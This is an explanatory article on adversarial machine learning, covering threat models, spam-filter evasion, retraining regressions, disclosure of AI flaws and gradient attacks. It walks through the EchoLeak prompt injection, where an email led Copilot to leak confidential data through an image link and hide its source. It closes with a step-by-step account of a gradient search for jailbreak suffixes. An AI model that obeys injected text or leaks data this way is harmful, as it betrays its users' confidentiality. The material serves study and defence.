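# Attacks that trick machine-learning models with crafted inputs: the threat model and the skill attackers need

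## Models that make security decisions, and the people who try to fool them

Many computer systems now leave security decisions to machine learning, software that learns its rules from examples. It sorts spam from ordinary mail, flags malicious programs, and compares the face in front of a camera with the photograph on a driving licence. More recently, companies have begun to connect language models to mailboxes, files and command lines. All of these systems have opponents who profit when the systems make mistakes. The field of adversarial machine learning studies what those opponents can do, and much of it concerns inputs, such as messages, files, pictures or sentences, that somebody has crafted so that the model gets them wrong.

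### From an input to a decision

A mail filter is a classifier, a program that puts each input into one of a fixed set of classes, in this case spam and legitimate mail. It first turns the message into features, mostly yes-or-no facts such as whether the word "watches" occurs. Each feature has a weight, a number the filter learned from messages people had already sorted. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) describes the simplest version, the linear classifier, which adds up the weights of the features present to get a score, w·x, and labels the message spam if w·x exceeds a threshold, T.

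Suppose a filter gives "cheap" a weight of 1.2, "watches" 2.0, "shipped" 0.3, "meeting" −0.9 and "regards" −0.8, and blocks any message whose total is above 2.5. A message with the first three words scores 3.5 and is blocked. If the spammer adds "meeting", the score falls to 2.6, which is still too high. Adding "regards" as well lowers it to 1.8, and the message gets through with its sales pitch intact. The filter's owner could catch it by lowering the threshold to 1.5, but that would also block a shop's genuine notice that the watches have shipped, which scores 2.3.

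Real filters face the same trade on a larger scale. Lowd and Meek trained two of them on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand, with almost 290,000 features, and chose thresholds at which each filter blocked 10% of the legitimate mail in their test set. (They thought that figure somewhat too high, because the volunteers labelled inconsistently.)

Neural networks, which do most image recognition and a lot of malware detection, replace the single sum with a very large set of learned numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. The last step is similar. The network produces a score for each class, and the system picks the class with the highest score or compares one score with a threshold.

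A language model takes a sequence of words and word fragments and produces a likely continuation, one fragment at a time. In a finished product, that sequence contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and often a document or web page that the software fetched to help with the answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to this combining of data and instructions in a single channel. It compares the problem to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

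An agent is a language model with tools. The model writes a request, such as one to open a mailbox, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads. The model continues from there, and the loop repeats until the task is done. A stranger's email therefore enters the same text as the owner's instructions, and the model may next write a command to forward a file. Issuing that command is also a security decision, even though nobody set a threshold for it.

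### Adversarial inputs and other attacks on models

An adversarial input is one that somebody built on purpose to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or unwanted output, regardless of how the input looks. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) take the same broad view in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They objected that researchers habitually studied only slight changes to inputs the model had handled correctly, often changes too small for a person to notice, and presented this as security work.

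Their counterexample is a man who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past software that looks for copied broadcasts. He can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, because his viewers will put up with that as long as they can follow the fight. A malware author can alter a program only in ways that still let it do its damage.

An evasion attack sends an adversarial input to a trained model. A poisoning attack comes earlier and corrupts the examples from which the model learns. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues tried poisoning SpamBayes, a filter that learns from labelled mail. By controlling 1% of the training messages, they could make the filter unusable. A better-informed attack on one particular legitimate email kept that email out of the victim's inbox 90% of the time. In model extraction, or model theft, the attacker sends queries and works out the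 model's parameters or design from the answers, without changing the model. Some attackers want the model itself, but a copy can also be used to practise evasion.

Attacks on language models at the time of use go by other names. Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text is in content the model reads for someone else, such as a web page or an incoming email, and the victim is then often the model's user. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and his input makes the model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues use "evasion" only for attacks on models that classify or predict, and they list language-model attacks separately. The methods overlap, though, because some jailbreaks are found with the same kind of mathematical search that researchers first used on image classifiers.

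### A short history

Spammers were fooling classifiers before researchers had a theory of it. *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2004) describes them adding common English words and nonsense words to their messages to mislead filters. In the same year, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, in *Adversarial Classification*, analysed spam detection as a contest against an opponent who keeps changing the data and knows the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek thought perfect knowledge was unrealistic, so in 2005 they assumed an opponent who could only send test messages and see which ones got through. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports their finding that, without such feedback, adding random or common words did little against a naive Bayes filter, a popular kind of linear classifier. In 2013 two groups, around Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, independently built adversarial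 inputs with gradients, lists of numbers that give the effect of each small change on the model's score. Szegedy's group showed that neural networks mislabelled images that looked unchanged to people. This drew so much attention that many papers date the whole field from it, a mistake that Biggio and Roli set out to correct in *Wild Patterns* (2017). Once chatbots reached the public, jailbreaks and prompt injection followed, and attacks could be written in ordinary sentences.

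### Goal, knowledge and access

The all-knowing spammer of 2004 and the 2005 spammer with a test account belong to different threat models. A threat model describes the goal, knowledge, access and means of the attacker a system has to withstand, and a filter that is safe under one threat model may offer no protection under another.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals by the kind of harm. An attacker who gets his spam past a filter violates the filter's integrity, because it keeps running but gives the answer he wants. If he makes the filter block so much good mail that the owner switches it off, he has attacked its availability. Extracting information about the training data or the model compromises privacy. For models that generate text or images, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the model's outputs.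 This is the goal of most jailbreaks. Gilmer and colleagues warn that if an attacker has an easier way to reach his goal that needs no error from the model, studying the model's errors may miss what matters for the system's security.

NIST's taxonomy calls an attacker's access "capabilities". An attacker may control the training data, with or without its labels, or the model's parameters or source code. He may control the inputs at the time of use, or be able to send queries and read the answers. For language models, the taxonomy adds control of resources, meaning documents or web pages that the model will take in later. Indirect prompt injection depends on this last capability, which can be very easy to get, since anyone can send an email.

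Two common labels describe how much an attacker knows about a model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters, as does anyone who downloads a model whose developer has released them. An attacker with black-box access can at most send inputs and see outputs. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box more strictly, to include knowledge of the training data and the model's design, and call the range in between "gray-box". They consider full knowledge a very strong assumption, which researchers make mainly to test a system against the worst case, and they call black-box attacks the most practical.

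Both labels are coarse. A black-box target may return a numerical score or only a verdict, and a score lets the attacker see whether he is getting closer. Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone attacks with no knowledge. To evade a malware detector that monitors programs as they run, for example, an attacker has to know or find out what kind of evidence it uses, because adding code that never runs will achieve nothing. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, divides the attacker's information into four kinds: about the model, the data, the training and the defence. The survey confirmed the general belief that information about the model matters most. It also found that attackers who lack it can do almost as well if they know enough about the training data or the training process, which suggests that keeping only the parameters secret protects a company less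 than it might hope.

NIST (2026) published a draft of the next edition on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks on agents and still includes goals, capabilities and knowledge among its headings. The 2025 edition is still the latest final version.

### What an attack demands of the attacker

Goal, knowledge and access describe the attacker's position but leave out most of what an attack requires. Whether someone could carry out a given method depends on five things: knowledge of the target, access to it, computing power, machine-learning skill, and skill in the attacked field, such as malware, phishing (fake messages and web pages that collect passwords) or fraud. Lowd and Meek's simulated attack on their two filters, which is old and simple, shows all five.

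Their spammer didn't know the filter's weights or threshold. He had only one spam message, one legitimate message, and lists of 1,000 to 23,000 English words that the filter might use. But he could send as many messages as he liked to a test account behind the filter and see which ones it blocked. The median attack took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and the word list, and the longest took more than six million. A mail provider might well notice that many messages. Lowd and Meek had designed their method to be easy to analyse, and they expected that someone with knowledge of the field could manage with far fewer queries.

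This attack needs little computing power, since the attacker only has to send mail and keep a tally. Computing power matters much more when attackers have to train their own model or run a large one that writes attacks for them.

The machine-learning skill went into designing the procedure. It starts from the legitimate message, which passes the filter, and turns it step by step into the spam, keeping every step that still passes and looking for single words that can replace two. Lowd and Meek proved that the result never needs more than twice the smallest possible number of changes. It did better in the experiments, where the spammer was within 17% of the optimum half the time and at worst 50% above it. The median disguise took 10 to 12 changed words against one filter and 23 to 34 against the other. These figures exclude the runs that could not start because swapping words in the body of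 the message did not reveal any word that mattered, which happened in 16.3% of runs for one filter and 27.6% for the other.

The simulation mostly assumed away the need for skill in the field. It counted every changed word equally, but a real spammer cares a great deal about which words are lost. Lowd and Meek point out that losing the product's name hurts a sales pitch more than losing most other words. The problem is harder in malware. The attacker may know exactly which features would lower the score and still be unable to change them without breaking the program. Someone who has written malware for years may have a better idea of which changes are possible than someone who has published on neural networks.

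The requirements can partly replace one another. Lowd and Meek's spammer made up for missing knowledge with queries, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum found that one kind of knowledge can make up for another. Skill differs in that someone else can supply it.

### Finding an attack and repeating one

In ordinary computer crime, the people who find attacks have long been separate from the people who use them. Biggio and Roli mention phishing kits, ready-made tools that break into vulnerable but legitimate websites and hide phishing pages inside them. Writing a kit takes discovery skill, the ability to find a working attack, because the writer has to understand how those sites fail. The user needs only reuse skill, enough to repeat an attack that somebody else found, which here means knowing how to start the program and what to do with the stolen passwords.

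Some attacks on models are much easier to repeat than others. A jailbreak is a piece of text that anyone can paste. A change computed for one photograph usually doesn't work on another, so anyone repeating the attack needs the program that computed it, and perhaps the model as well. Researchers have also found ways to make attacks easier to reuse. Vassilev and colleagues describe "universal" changes that work when added to most images, and universal strings of text that work on many different requests.

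Defenders can learn to recognise copied attacks. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any fixed procedure for making adversarial inputs, if it ignores the defender's current model, produces a recognisable family of inputs. A defender who collects samples can train a new model on them. An attacker can avoid this by computing the attack afresh against each new model, but that requires access and skill every time. Lowd and Meek ended their paper by asking whether the knowledge that defeats a classifier today would still be useful tomorrow against a filter that its owner retrains often. When such retraining works, an attacker who can only copy has to wait for someone with the skill to discover a new attack.

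## How a model adds a new way into a computer system

A company retrains its spam filter because it usually can't make a smaller repair, as it could with ordinary software. Suppose a program copies a visitor's text into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the text's length. Text that is too long spills into the memory next to it, and an attacker who chooses the excess carefully can get the computer to run it as code. This is a buffer overflow, one of the classic exploits. A programmer who finds the flaw can add the missing check, and once the company ships a new version, the attack stops working on every machine that installs it.

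The disguised spam with "meeting" and "regards" added gets through because of the weights the filter gives those two words. It learned these weights from mail in which both words came mostly from honest senders. The code has no missing check and adds up the weights correctly, so a programmer reading it line by line would find no fault. Nobody can simply delete the weights, because they are right for most of the mail the filter handles.

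### A fault without a location

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, has published a vulnerability note on this problem and places the fault "in the algorithm". The note covers classifiers trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a model's parameters to reduce its errors. These include practically every neural network. According to the note, an attacker who can interact with such a model can always fool it, although how much interaction this takes is not always clear.

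Programmers normally protect a system by rejecting invalid input before the rest of the program processes it. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) describe trying to apply this and other standard practices to machine-learning systems that had millions of users and to which they had full access. They found that for many systems nobody could say what a valid input was. A car's vision software, for instance, should ignore a picture of a stop sign projected onto the road, but the large image collections used for training don't label printed or projected objects separately from real ones. A developer can train a second model to reject such inputs, but that model will probably have blind spots too.

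Publishing a model's parameters gives attackers the most efficient way to compute adversarial inputs. This complicates the usual advice from many security specialists, who want a system's internals published so that more people look for flaws and the designers can't rely on secrecy. Evtimov and colleagues noticed that designers of machine-learning systems preferred to keep the details hidden.

### Retraining moves the errors about

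Retraining is the closest thing to a patch, but it adjusts many parameters at once, and a model that improves on average can get worse on particular inputs. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*. They took seven image classifiers other researchers had built to resist small adversarial changes, and simulated updates by replacing one with another. For each of 2,000 test pictures, they searched for a successful attack on the old model and then, separately, for one on the new model. Even when the new model was more resistant overall, roughly 2% to 6% of the pictures withstood attack on the old model but not on the new one.

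An update can make a model more robust on average while making some inputs newly vulnerable. In one of Angioni and colleagues' updates, the share of pictures on which the attack succeeded fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, a difference of 18 pictures. But 126 pictures had become newly vulnerable, while 144 others had become safe. The researchers propose penalising the new model during training for failing where the old one succeeded. In this case, that reduced the number of newly vulnerable pictures from 126 to 120.

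Malware detectors have the same problem even when nobody attacks the model mathematically. Antivirus companies see so many new files (one testing institute counts about 450,000 new malicious programs a day) that retraining on everything they have collected becomes impractical, but they can update the detector mainly on recent samples instead. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, tested several ways of doing this and found that up to 3–6% of the malware a detector had caught before an update got past it afterwards. This can happen even when the detector's overall accuracy improves. Adding a penalty for such reversals cut them by as much as half.

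An attacker could exploit this with very little skill. *MADAR* (2025) describes a "retrograde malware attack", in which the attacker waits for the detector to be updated and then sends old malware again, perhaps slightly modified. The scenario assumes the worst case, in which the detector's owner updates it only on new samples, and it is a threat model rather than a record of real attacks.

Owners can also retrain on the attacks themselves. *Mal-D2GAN* (2025) presents a program that learns to generate adversarial malware. After retraining, one common type of detector caught all of the program's earlier output. When the attacker then retrained the program against the updated detector, the detector caught 0.29% of the new output. Two older generators did worse in the same test. After they were retrained, the updated detector caught everything one produced and 17% of what the other produced.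 How long a retrained detector stays effective therefore depends a good deal on the attacker's tools.

Updating a model can also be slow. Evtimov and colleagues saw systems where other software relied on a model's outputs following a familiar pattern, or used stored outputs from the old version. Engineers had to run the old model beside the new one until enough new data had built up, so exploitable flaws often went unfixed for long periods. The researchers found it more practical to leave the model alone and put separate defences in front of it, because engineers could change those quickly.

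### A poor fit with vulnerability reporting

Software companies and outside researchers have a shared routine for handling flaws. The researcher tells the company privately and gives it time to prepare a fix. The flaw gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, so that everyone can identify it, and a severity score, which helps system owners decide what to patch first. This routine works best when the flaw is in a named product, the range of affected versions is known, and a later version is safe.

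Spring and Householder (2021), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, examined what would happen if flaws in learning algorithms or individual trained models received CVE numbers. Neither is an obvious choice for numbering, because a number for the algorithm would cover most neural networks in existence, and a number for one trained model might be out of date after the next retraining.

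*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports the findings of a July 2022 workshop on AI vulnerabilities. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a technology-policy programme at Stanford University held the workshop for specialists from industry, government, universities and the law. AI vulnerabilities arise from the way training data and the training algorithm interact, so developers can rarely predict them before training or test every possible input afterwards. Fixing a vulnerability may require expensive retraining, may worsen the model's performance on legitimate inputs, or may not be feasible. Where a company updates a model continually, or adapts copies of it to many devices, an attack or defence that works on one version may fail on another.

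It is often unclear what counts as a vulnerability in a machine-learning model. The workshop's example was a person whose sunglasses make it harder for a face-recognition system to identify him. He may be attacking the system, or he may be wearing them because of the sun. A missing length check is clearly a vulnerability, because no legitimate visitor needs to overwrite the program's memory.

Musser and colleagues expected companies that could not remove a flaw to be more likely to keep the system running and try to limit the harm. Even so, the participants did not want a separate reporting system for AI. They thought existing processes could cover many AI vulnerabilities if security staff and machine-learning specialists worked together much more closely.

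Musser and colleagues were similarly cautious about the law, advising against a new offence and preferring to see what the courts would do. The main American anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, relies heavily on unauthorised access, which many attacks on models don't need, since anyone may send an email or stand in front of a camera. Other parts of the statute cover damage to a computer, and workshop participants thought that other laws probably already prohibited malicious attacks.

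The workshop's participants had little evidence about actual attacks. Most of what they knew came from academic experiments, security companies and firms testing their own systems, and several people from industry and government said they had no network for sharing information about incidents. The workshop's report records what specialists agreed on before the release of ChatGPT, but later work suggests that reporting has remained a problem. Piao, Li and Woods examined 264 vendors in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting a flaw and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026) that researchers who discovered jailbreaks still had no safe and reliable way to tell the companies. They add that a company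 can usually fix a particular jailbreak once it knows about it, so reporting one is worthwhile even though the model will have other weaknesses.

### The same mistake in four places

A wrong answer from a model may do its owner no harm, or it may expose a whole company's files. According to the CERT/CC note, the impact depends on the model's purpose and the system around it. These factors determine whether fooling the model is worth the effort for an attacker.

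The most familiar use of a model is as a detector, which looks for something bad and stops it. When a malware detector misses a file, the victim is roughly as exposed as he would have been without the detector. The attacker still needs malware that works and somebody to open it. Antivirus products often also use signatures, which match files against known malware. Ghiani and colleagues point out that signatures recognise old malware dependably but fail when the attacker modifies it slightly. Signatures are therefore least likely to make up for the model's mistake when the file is a slightly altered version of known malware.

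A router decides where an input goes next, and may make no judgement about danger. If an attacker can fool a weak router, he doesn't have to fool the better-defended model it sends inputs to. Gmail, whose attachment scanner handles hundreds of billions of files a week, uses a model called Magika to identify each file's type. *Magika* (2024) explains that running every specialised scanner on every file could take too much computing power, so the type determines which scanner gets the file. If the router mistakes a malicious PDF for another kind of file, the PDF scanner may never examine it. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) got malware through Gmail this way in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*.

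Evtimov and colleagues found that vulnerabilities in the systems they examined often came from the code that combined several models' outputs, and that making each model more accurate did not remove them. When one model failed to stop an invalid input, the models after it had to process data unlike what they were built for, and an adversarial input could then compromise the whole system.

When a model decides who may enter a system, fooling it is usually harder than evading a detector, because the attacker needs a particular wrong answer. Malware gets past a detector if the model takes it for any harmless program, whereas a thief at a bank's face check has to look like the account holder. He also controls only what is in front of the camera, not the individual pixels. Sharif and colleagues showed in 2016 that specially designed glasses frames could mislead face-recognition models, but Evtimov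 and colleagues regard such physical attacks as much more expensive than altering an image file. In their video tests, the effect of adversarial objects came and went from one frame to the next. However, an impostor who succeeds can reach everything the real customer could, and the rest of the system may not check his face again.

A fooled agent can read, write or send things using the permissions its user has given it. An attacker who can place text where the agent will read it can try to make the agent use those permissions for him, even if he has no account on the system, no malware and no way to talk to the model directly.

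### Why instructions and data share a channel

The comparison with SQL injection, which NIST's taxonomy also makes, helps explain how this happens. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to many databases. Suppose an online shop looks up a customer's orders by taking the name the customer types and pasting it into an SQL command. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can change what the command does, and perhaps read every other customer's orders.

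Programmers can reliably prevent this attack with a parameterised query. The shop's program sends the command with a gap in it and supplies the name separately. The database then treats whatever fills the gap as a name to search for, even if it looks like a command.

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. The developer can put markers around the email and tell the model to treat the contents as information only, but the markers and the warning are tokens too. Training makes the model more likely to treat the email as information only, but the model still has no separate input in which text cannot act as an instruction.

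On 8 December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by its technical director for platforms research, who signs as David C. He argues that security professionals are making a dangerous mistake when they treat the two attacks as alike, though he accepts that they look similar. In his example, a recruiter asks a language model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve it. Like the visitor to the online shop, the candidate has supplied data that works as an instruction. Parameterised queries prevent this in SQL by keeping data separate from instructions, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will find an equivalent for language models, because they only ever predict the next token.

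David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he advises them to assume that some attacks on a language model will succeed, and to work out the damage as if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools.

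The comparison with SQL injection explains the cause well, and it may also fit the history. SQL injection became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after many websites had added databases without protecting them. Safer defaults made it rare only after a decade of break-ins, and David C fears that companies adding language models to most of their applications will repeat this. The comparison does not fit the cure. It also does not fit detection, because SQL has a grammar, while ordinary language offers endless ways to phrase an instruction. A filter that blocks one well-known phrase stops only the attackers who use it.

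David C's pessimism is a judgement about how current models work, and he offers no proof that separation is impossible. Developers can restore some separation outside the model, with ordinary code that decides which actions an agent may take after reading a stranger's text. This code limits the agent's actions, but the model remains as easy to confuse as before.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's own documents. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could make it leak confidential information by sending an employee one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed it in May, and it became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the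 discoverers' account.

The email consisted of text, with no malicious attachment. Its instructions appeared to be for the employee, and it did not mention Copilot or AI. The employee didn't have to open it or click on anything. He only had to later ask Copilot a question that Copilot's search software matched to the email.

The attackers could make Copilot more likely to retrieve their email. Search software of this kind often converts texts into lists of numbers and fetches the texts whose numbers are closest to the question's. Aim's researchers considered sending many slightly misspelled copies of the instructions, so that the copies' numbers would be widely spread. In a trial with one of OpenAI's models for this task, small changes to the characters moved a text further from its original than two phrases on unrelated subjects were from each other. But the researchers didn't know which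 model Copilot used, so they settled for one long email divided into sections, each with a heading about a different everyday office matter. This worked well enough in their demonstration.

Copilot could read the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal company sites and Teams chats. When it fetched the outsider's email to help answer a question, the email entered the same sequence of tokens as the confidential material. The email instructed the model to find the most sensitive information in that sequence and put it into the web address of an image on the attacker's server. When Copilot's answer appeared on the screen, the browser tried to load the image, and the request sent the information to the attacker. The attack could leak anything in the sequence, including the earlier conversation and the documents Copilot had fetched.

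Several safeguards should have prevented this. Only employees could use Copilot, but the attacker didn't need to use it. Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injections in incoming text missed the email, which seemed to address a person. Copilot also removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter overlooked a less common way of writing the same link. The browser could load images only from approved sites, which excluded the attacker's server but included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it. Copilot normally cites its sources, which might have alerted the employee, so the attacker included in the email a reason for Copilot not to mention it.

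Two of these failures, in the link filter and the Teams service, were ordinary software flaws that engineers could find and fix in the code. The classifier's miss and the model's compliance with a stranger's email were failures of learned behaviour. Microsoft closed the route without having to solve prompt injection in general. It made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to update, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* record, a public database entry for the flaw, has only a dash for the affected version.

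Aim's researchers also claim that no setting available to a customer's administrators could have stopped the attack. Aim sells protection against such attacks, but the claim is consistent with the fact that Microsoft had to make the repair.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone weaponised a prompt injection to steal data from an AI system in real use. "Weaponised" is too strong, because the theft took place in a demonstration and they report no evidence that criminals ever used the flaw. Its novelty is also debatable. Willison, commenting on *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, described it as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. He thinks the danger arises whenever a system combines private data, text from an attacker and a way for data to get out.

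Finding EchoLeak took considerable skill, though little of it was in machine learning. The researchers had to know how browsers load images and search Microsoft's approved sites for one that would pass a request along. The first route they found, through SharePoint, required the victim to accept an invitation, so they kept looking until they found the Teams service. Before the flaw was fixed, someone who obtained the finished email would have needed only to insert their own server's address and send it.

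### A forged click in 2026

An attacker can also gain an agent's permissions through flaws in the code around it, without any adversarial input. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, an Anthropic browser extension that can work with a user's mail and documents. The extension has nine built-in tasks and waits for the user to click before starting one, but it did not check whether a person had made the click. Any other extension in the same browser could forge a click with six lines of code, and Claude would then read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar.

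The attacker doesn't have to deceive the model. The missing check is the same kind of error that causes a buffer overflow, and programmers can fix it in the same way. The attacker must first get an extension into the victim's browser, which is harder than sending an email. But the extension doesn't need permission to read the victim's mail, because Claude already has it. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical for users who had turned on "Act without asking" mode, in which Claude reads the mail silently.

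## Attacks by someone who has the model

The forged click exploited a flaw in ordinary code, so the attacker didn't need to know anything about Claude's parameters. At the other extreme, an attacker has the model itself. Lowd and Meek's spammer couldn't see the filter's weights, so he had to send thousands of test messages. With the weights, he could have calculated the best change on his own computer, without the mail provider seeing any tests. These white-box methods use more mathematics than any other attack on models, but the basic calculation is short enough to do by hand.

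### Many small changes add up

A linear classifier's score can be written as w·x + b, where x is the list of inputs, w is the list of weights, and b is a fixed number that replaces the threshold. The classifier gives one answer when the score is above zero and the other when it is below. The spam filter's inputs were yes-or-no facts, so the spammer could only add or remove whole words. An image classifier's inputs are the pixels' brightness values, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, and an attacker can change all of them slightly.

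Suppose he wants to lower the score and may change each input by at most ε (epsilon). His best move is to lower every input that has a positive weight by ε and raise every input that has a negative weight by ε:

x′ = x − ε · sign(w)

The sign function replaces each weight with +1 or −1. Every input now pushes the score down by ε times the size of its weight, so the total fall is

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

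With 1,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.1 (ignoring signs) and ε = 0.05, the score falls by 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 5. A picture that scored 4 now scores −1, and the classifier changes its answer. Changing a single typical pixel by 0.05 would move the score by only 0.005.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this argument to explain why changes too small to notice can fool a model. The shift in the score grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on the change to each input stays the same. Random noise doesn't have this effect, because most of the changes to the score cancel out. If all 1,000 weights in the example are 0.1 in size and the attacker raises or lowers each input by 0.05 at random, the score typically moves by only about 0.16. A classifier can therefore handle grainy photographs well and still be fooled by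 someone who knows its weights.

Goodfellow and his co-authors tried the calculation on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier misclassified 1.6% of the original digits and 99% of those altered with ε = 0.25. An ε of 0.25 is a large change for a photograph, but these digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read the altered ones easily.

### From one step to many

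In a neural network, the effect of making one pixel brighter depends on the layers in between and on all the other pixels, so no single weight determines it. But the attacker can compute the gradient, which lists how much the output would change if each pixel in the current picture changed slightly. He needs no new mathematics for this, because developers already use a suitable routine, backpropagation, to train networks. It works backwards through the layers to find how much each parameter contributed to an error. The attacker runs the same routine, but leaves the parameters alone and calculates the contribution of each pixel.

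Goodfellow and colleagues put the gradient where the weights had been and called the result the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is, given its parameters θ, the input x and the correct label y. ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the input. The formula has a plus sign because the attacker wants the loss to rise. If he wants one particular wrong label, he uses the loss for that label and changes the plus sign to a minus.

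The attack takes one pass forward through the network and one pass back. With ε = 0.25, it made one network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. In a demonstration on a photograph, it changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, without changing any pixel by more than about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

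The method has held up better than the theory behind it. Goodfellow and his co-authors supposed that networks behave almost linearly around any picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by following the straight line from a picture to its adversarial version. The line crossed many regions where the network followed different linear rules, more than lines in random directions did. A gradient computed at the start of a long step may therefore be inaccurate by the end.

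The natural remedy is to take smaller steps and compute the gradient again after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard strong attack, under the name projected gradient descent:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π brings any input value that has changed by more than ε back within ε of its original value. If ε is 0.05 and a pixel started at 0.40, it must stay between 0.35 and 0.45. The search usually begins from a random point inside these limits.

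*Evasion Attacks*, a teaching study by Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), compares the two methods by attacking a small network with one step and with 20 steps. Before the attacks, the network misread only 1.4% of handwritten digits.

| Largest change per pixel (ε) | Digits misread after the one-step attack | Digits misread after the 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| 0.10 | 15.4% | 24.9% |
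| 0.15 | 39.8% | 67.5% |
| 0.20 | 72.1% | 94.0% |
| 0.30 | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The extra steps help most with the medium-sized changes in the middle of the table. With very small changes neither attack achieves much, and with very large ones a single step is nearly enough.

To test whether a cleverer attacker could do much better than this, Mądry and colleagues restarted their search 100,000 times from different points around each of several pictures. The runs ended in different places but at nearly the same loss, so they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. They then used the attack to make adversarial versions of the training pictures and taught the network to label those correctly, a defence called adversarial training. Their digit classifier was right more than 89% of the time against the strongest attacks they tried, but a similar classifier for small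 colour photographs was right only 46% of the time.

Other defenders tried to deny the attacker a usable gradient. Some first cleaned up each picture with a step that has no gradient, and others added randomness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on hiding the gradient, and the researchers broke six of those completely and the seventh partly. Where a cleaning step left the picture almost unchanged, for example, they applied it normally when running the model but computed the gradient as if the step did nothing. Where the defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Mądry's adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on hiding the gradient, and their attacks did not disprove its claims.

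### Words and bytes

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but he can only replace a word or leave it. He could guess at replacements, and Hummel and colleagues tried something similar on a language model trained to recognise spam text messages. They misspelled words, added spaces and put a friendly phrase at the end without using the model to choose the changes, and none of the messages got through.

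Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, found a way to use the gradient to guide token swaps. They sought a short text that would jailbreak a chatbot when added to a request. Their loss was the negative logarithm of the probability that the answer would open by agreeing to the request. A model that has begun to agree tends to continue, so the attacker doesn't have to specify the rest of the answer.

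Inside a language model, each position in the text starts out as a long list of numbers, with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for the token at that position is 1 and all the others are 0. Nobody can type three tenths of a token, but the gradient with respect to these entries still exists, and it gives a rough forecast of how the loss would change if another token took that place. Zou's method, greedy coordinate gradient search, uses the forecast to draw up a shortlist and then checks the candidates properly. For an added text of 20 tokens, it works like this:

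1. Compute the gradient at all 20 positions and, for each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the best forecasts. This gives 5,120 possible single swaps.
2. Pick 512 of these swaps at random.
3. Run the model on each of the 512 altered texts and keep the one with the lowest loss.
4. Start again from that text, for 500 rounds in all.

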